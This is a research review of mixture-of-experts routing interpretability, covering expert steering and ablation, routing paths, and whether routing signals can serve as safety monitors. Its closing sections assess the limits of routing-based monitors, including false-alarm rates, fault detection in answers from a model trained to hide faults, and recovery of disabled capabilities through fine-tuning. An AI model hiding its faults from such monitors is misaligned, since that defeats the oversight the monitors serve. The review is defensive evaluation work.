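Ivan Ternovtsii and Yurii Bilak tested whether individual experts can be controlled in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. Their model, Semantic Trajectory MoE, has eight layers of 1,024 experts. Each expert reads the hidden state along one direction and writes along another. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's.

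Each expert's output direction can be translated into the words it makes more likely. Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the top ten words for all 8,192 experts and found that about 15% clearly promoted words from one category, such as European capitals. About 65% were moderately polysemantic, 8% turned one kind of input into another kind of output, and 12% mostly handled very common tokens and fragments. One output direction can still promote unrelated words, and these counts don't support the abstract's description of the experts as "monosemantic by construction".

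The interventions had large effects on some of the clear specialists:

- Moving tokens towards an expert for time words raised the probability of such words in 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%.
- Blocking that expert lowered the probability by 34% on relevant prompts, and blocking a geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23%.
- Blocking the chosen experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" did almost nothing, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.
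- After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", disabling one expert cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control. Only about 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts run on each token, so a random one would almost never have been active. Blocking a different active expert would be a fairer comparison. Ternovtsii and Bilak also rewrote the geographic expert's output, and this test is more convincing because it left unrelated prompts unchanged.

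These results show control over kinds of words but don't establish control over domains. Making "before" and "after" more likely is very different from removing medical knowledge, and steering towards legal and military words raised their probability by only about 20%. The models had 76–84 million parameters and learned from Wikipedia articles, so the results are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. Experts chosen by an ordinary linear router could also be steered, so control doesn't seem to require the geometric router. That finding may carry over to larger models.

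### Reading paths instead of experts

Ye and colleagues argue that researchers should interpret the sequence of experts a token visits rather than single experts. They call the part of the hidden state that the router can read "control" and the rest "content".

In six models, simple classifiers predicted the current layer's top expert from the control part about 99% of the time. This is almost guaranteed, because only the control part affects the router. The control part predicted the next layer's top expert only about 35% of the time, while the content part did so 65–75% of the time. The information that determines routing therefore changes from layer to layer, and a single layer's expert selection shows only part of what the model is doing with a token.

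In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons took visibly different paths through the 48 layers depending on whether they marked a type in Python code, introduced a list or separated hours from minutes. A study of single tokens would treat them all as the same. But the paths distinguish the colon's function rather than the text's domain, since medical and legal texts both use colons to introduce lists.

To test the idea more systematically, Ye and colleagues sorted tokens into 32 clusters in each layer of gpt-oss-20b, then grouped tokens that shared clusters from layer 8 to layer 16. They did this separately for the control part, the content part and the whole hidden state. An automated rater found at least 95% of the groups interpretable in all three cases, so the ratings don't favour the control part. But the control groups contained more varied words, so they weren't just repeated occurrences of one word.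 Ten tokens from a control group included 4.3 different words on average, compared with 1.1 for content groups and 1.4 for the whole hidden state.

Long paths are hard to interpret because they rarely recur, and people can't learn what a path means from one example. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured the paths of about seven million tokens through 24 layers with 16 experts each. With ordinary routing, the entropy of the paths was 22.2 bits. It would have been about 22.7 bits if every token had taken a different path, so most paths must have been nearly unique. The common paths specialised in punctuation, names, time expressions and verbs such as "said", which again are not domains.

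Ye and colleagues use a shorter stretch of layers, which helps, but they don't report how many tokens fall into coherent groups. Their evidence supports paths as a better unit for describing routing. They didn't test how changing a path affects the output, and they describe the effect on behaviour as an open question.

Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, record influences between layers exactly. They give the routers a separate list of 128 numbers that the experts can't read. Each layer adds an update $\Delta s_\ell$ to this list, so its contribution to expert $a$'s lead over expert $b$ in layer $L$ is a simple sum:

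$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot s_L = \sum_{\ell < L} (w_a - w_b)\cdot \Delta s_\ell$$

Here $s_L$ is the list when it reaches layer $L$, and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the weights that layer's router applies to it for experts $a$ and $b$. Removing the list's contribution changed the selected pair of experts in 88% of decisions in one model family and 70% in another, so the routers clearly used it. But they also use the ordinary hidden state, which the record omits, and Javat and Kazakov call the record "not a complete causal explanation of routing". It can show that layer 5 favoured expert $a$, but not whether the reason was related to medicine.

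### Three tests of routing as evidence

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick accept that routing differs between large collections of text, but they doubt that people can learn much from routing about a single problem or answer. They ran three tests of this.

To compare different solutions to the same problem, the study took solutions by 60 models to 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with four attempts per problem, and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, it found the smallest set of experts that received 80% of the router's selections. It then measured the overlap between two solutions by dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in at least one.

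When different models solved the same problem, the routing of their solutions overlapped by only about 60%. The overlap was about the same when one model solved different problems, and much higher when one model attempted the same problem repeatedly. This pattern held in every layer. The model that wrote a solution apparently affects its routing about as much as the problem does.

The result is less dramatic than it sounds. If two solutions each have 20 most-used experts, an overlap of 60% means that they share 15 of the 25 distinct experts between them. The abstract compares the figure with "entirely different questions", but those pairs had the same author and so probably a similar style. Because the test included no pairs that differed in both problem and author, we can't tell how much a shared problem raises the overlap. All 30 problems were also competition maths, so a maths expert could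 have been active in every solution. The test undermines claims about what we can infer from routing about individual problems, but not the claim that some experts are used more for maths.

The team gave Ling-mini, a model trained to follow instructions, pairs of similar requests. Some pairs asked about different concepts in the same style, some asked for the same concept in plain or mathematical language, and others asked for competition problems to be solved in different languages. Expert use was nearly identical while the model read the two prompts in each pair. While it wrote the answers, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others.

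The researchers conclude that routing on the prompt can't predict routing during the answer. They showed that, for a few pairs of prompts in one model, similar routing on the prompts didn't mean similar routing during the answers, but they didn't train a classifier to predict one from the other. Paired prompts that share most of their words will have similar average routing, but a classifier might have been able to use the routing on the few words that differ, such as "in French". Still, an audit that averages expert use over the prompt could miss how the model routes during the answer.

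In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a question from a very difficult exam and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon used almost the same experts. To test how general this was, researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen using one handwritten paragraph. This raised the prediction error on prompts by less than 10% for four different topics. Removing the other experts mattered much more when the text also included answers.

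The team suspects that the late layers are already preparing the opening of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, which is the same for every prompt. In line with this, removing the chat formatting reduced the convergence, and ERNIE-4.5, a model without such reasoning, didn't show a comparable effect. Other models' routing converged when the team repeated the input up to 12 times. The convergence is therefore mostly a problem for anyone inspecting the late layers of a reasoning model while it processes the prompt. The middle layers, or the answer itself, may be more informative.

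These tests concern whether people can interpret routing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also found that routers were less confident when the words of a text were shuffled or reversed, a signal that needs no interpretation. It could help to detect garbled input, but harmful requests are usually written in normal language.

### What a monitor would have to detect

Nuriyev and Kulp reconstructed over 90% of tokens from lists of selected experts, so routing clearly contains a lot of information. But recovering the text is of little use to a developer who can already read it. To be useful for monitoring, routing has to provide information that the prompt and answer don't, or provide the same information with less effort.

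Early results on harmful prompts are mixed at best. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) compared how strongly benign and harmful prompts activated Mixtral's 256 experts across all layers, and found only modest separation. Gradient-based scores, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each expert, were concentrated in far fewer experts. The choice of measure therefore affects which experts look relevant to safety.

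*RouteScan* (2026) proposes auditing safety using the number of prompt tokens each expert processes. These counts leave traces in GPU activity, so an auditor might not need access to the text, which could be an advantage when the text is private. But the method relies on prompt processing, the phase in which Ling-mini's paired prompts looked alike and gpt-oss-20b's late layers converged, so it would need testing on harmful answers to innocent-looking prompts.

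Using routing to flag one kind of error is a narrower goal and seems more realistic. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) feeds routing signals from models that process images and text into an "absence detector". If the detector responds, the model is prompted to review its answer. Nobody has to label the experts, and a false alarm only leads to an extra check. However, the detector is a classifier trained for that error, so it doesn't offer a general way to interpret the model.

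### EMO's proposals

Wang, Bhagia and Min make two proposals for future work that they did not test. First, a developer could disable the experts associated with spam, gambling or adult content in an app for children, or restrict access to biomedical knowledge that could be misused. Second, a developer could investigate cases where a maths question strongly activates experts for creative writing or low-quality web pages.

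The subset results don't show that a developer can remove a subject by switching off its experts, because the remaining experts might also be able to handle it. EMO's training may make this more likely, since it regularly makes the model work without some of its experts, and others may have learned to handle the same subjects. The attention layers and the shared expert would also remain active and could hold part of the knowledge.

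The spam cluster is a group of tokens with similar routing, not a list of experts, so developers couldn't simply switch it off either. They would have to choose which experts to disable, and some of those probably also process harmless text.

Park and colleagues removed the experts in Monet whose activity was most correlated with toxic text. Removing 4.1% of the experts lowered the probability of toxic output on toxic prompts from 93% to 77%, with no loss on general benchmarks. Removing 14.4% lowered it to 56% and lowered benchmark scores by about one point. These reductions are useful, but the method is not reliable enough to keep a capability away from a determined user.

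A fair test would disable EMO's top medical experts, using the removal test that Salomone and colleagues ran on Command A+, and would include neighbouring subjects such as biology. For comparison, it would also disable the same number of legal experts. Testers would then try to recover the medical knowledge by rephrasing questions, translating them or briefly fine-tuning the model. If a few hundred training examples restored it, disabling the experts would offer little protection against misuse of a model whose weights are public.

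The mismatch alarm needs a different test, because unusual routing does not always indicate a fault. A maths problem about the rhyme scheme of a sonnet, for example, should activate poetry experts. False alarms can also outnumber correct ones when faults are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is faulty, and the alarm flags 80% of faulty answers and 5% of sound ones. Among 100,000 answers, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct.

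EMO's routing also tends to settle early in a document and stay stable. This makes the subject easy to identify, but the routing might still look like maths after the answer has gone wrong. To test an alarm based on routing, testers would need answers with known faults, including some from a model trained to hide them, and would have to measure how many faults it catches at an acceptable rate of false alarms. They should compare it with a classifier that reads only the answer, and run both on EMO and its standard counterpart. If the alarm beat the classifier in EMO but not in the standard model, the document pools would have made routing more useful for monitoring.
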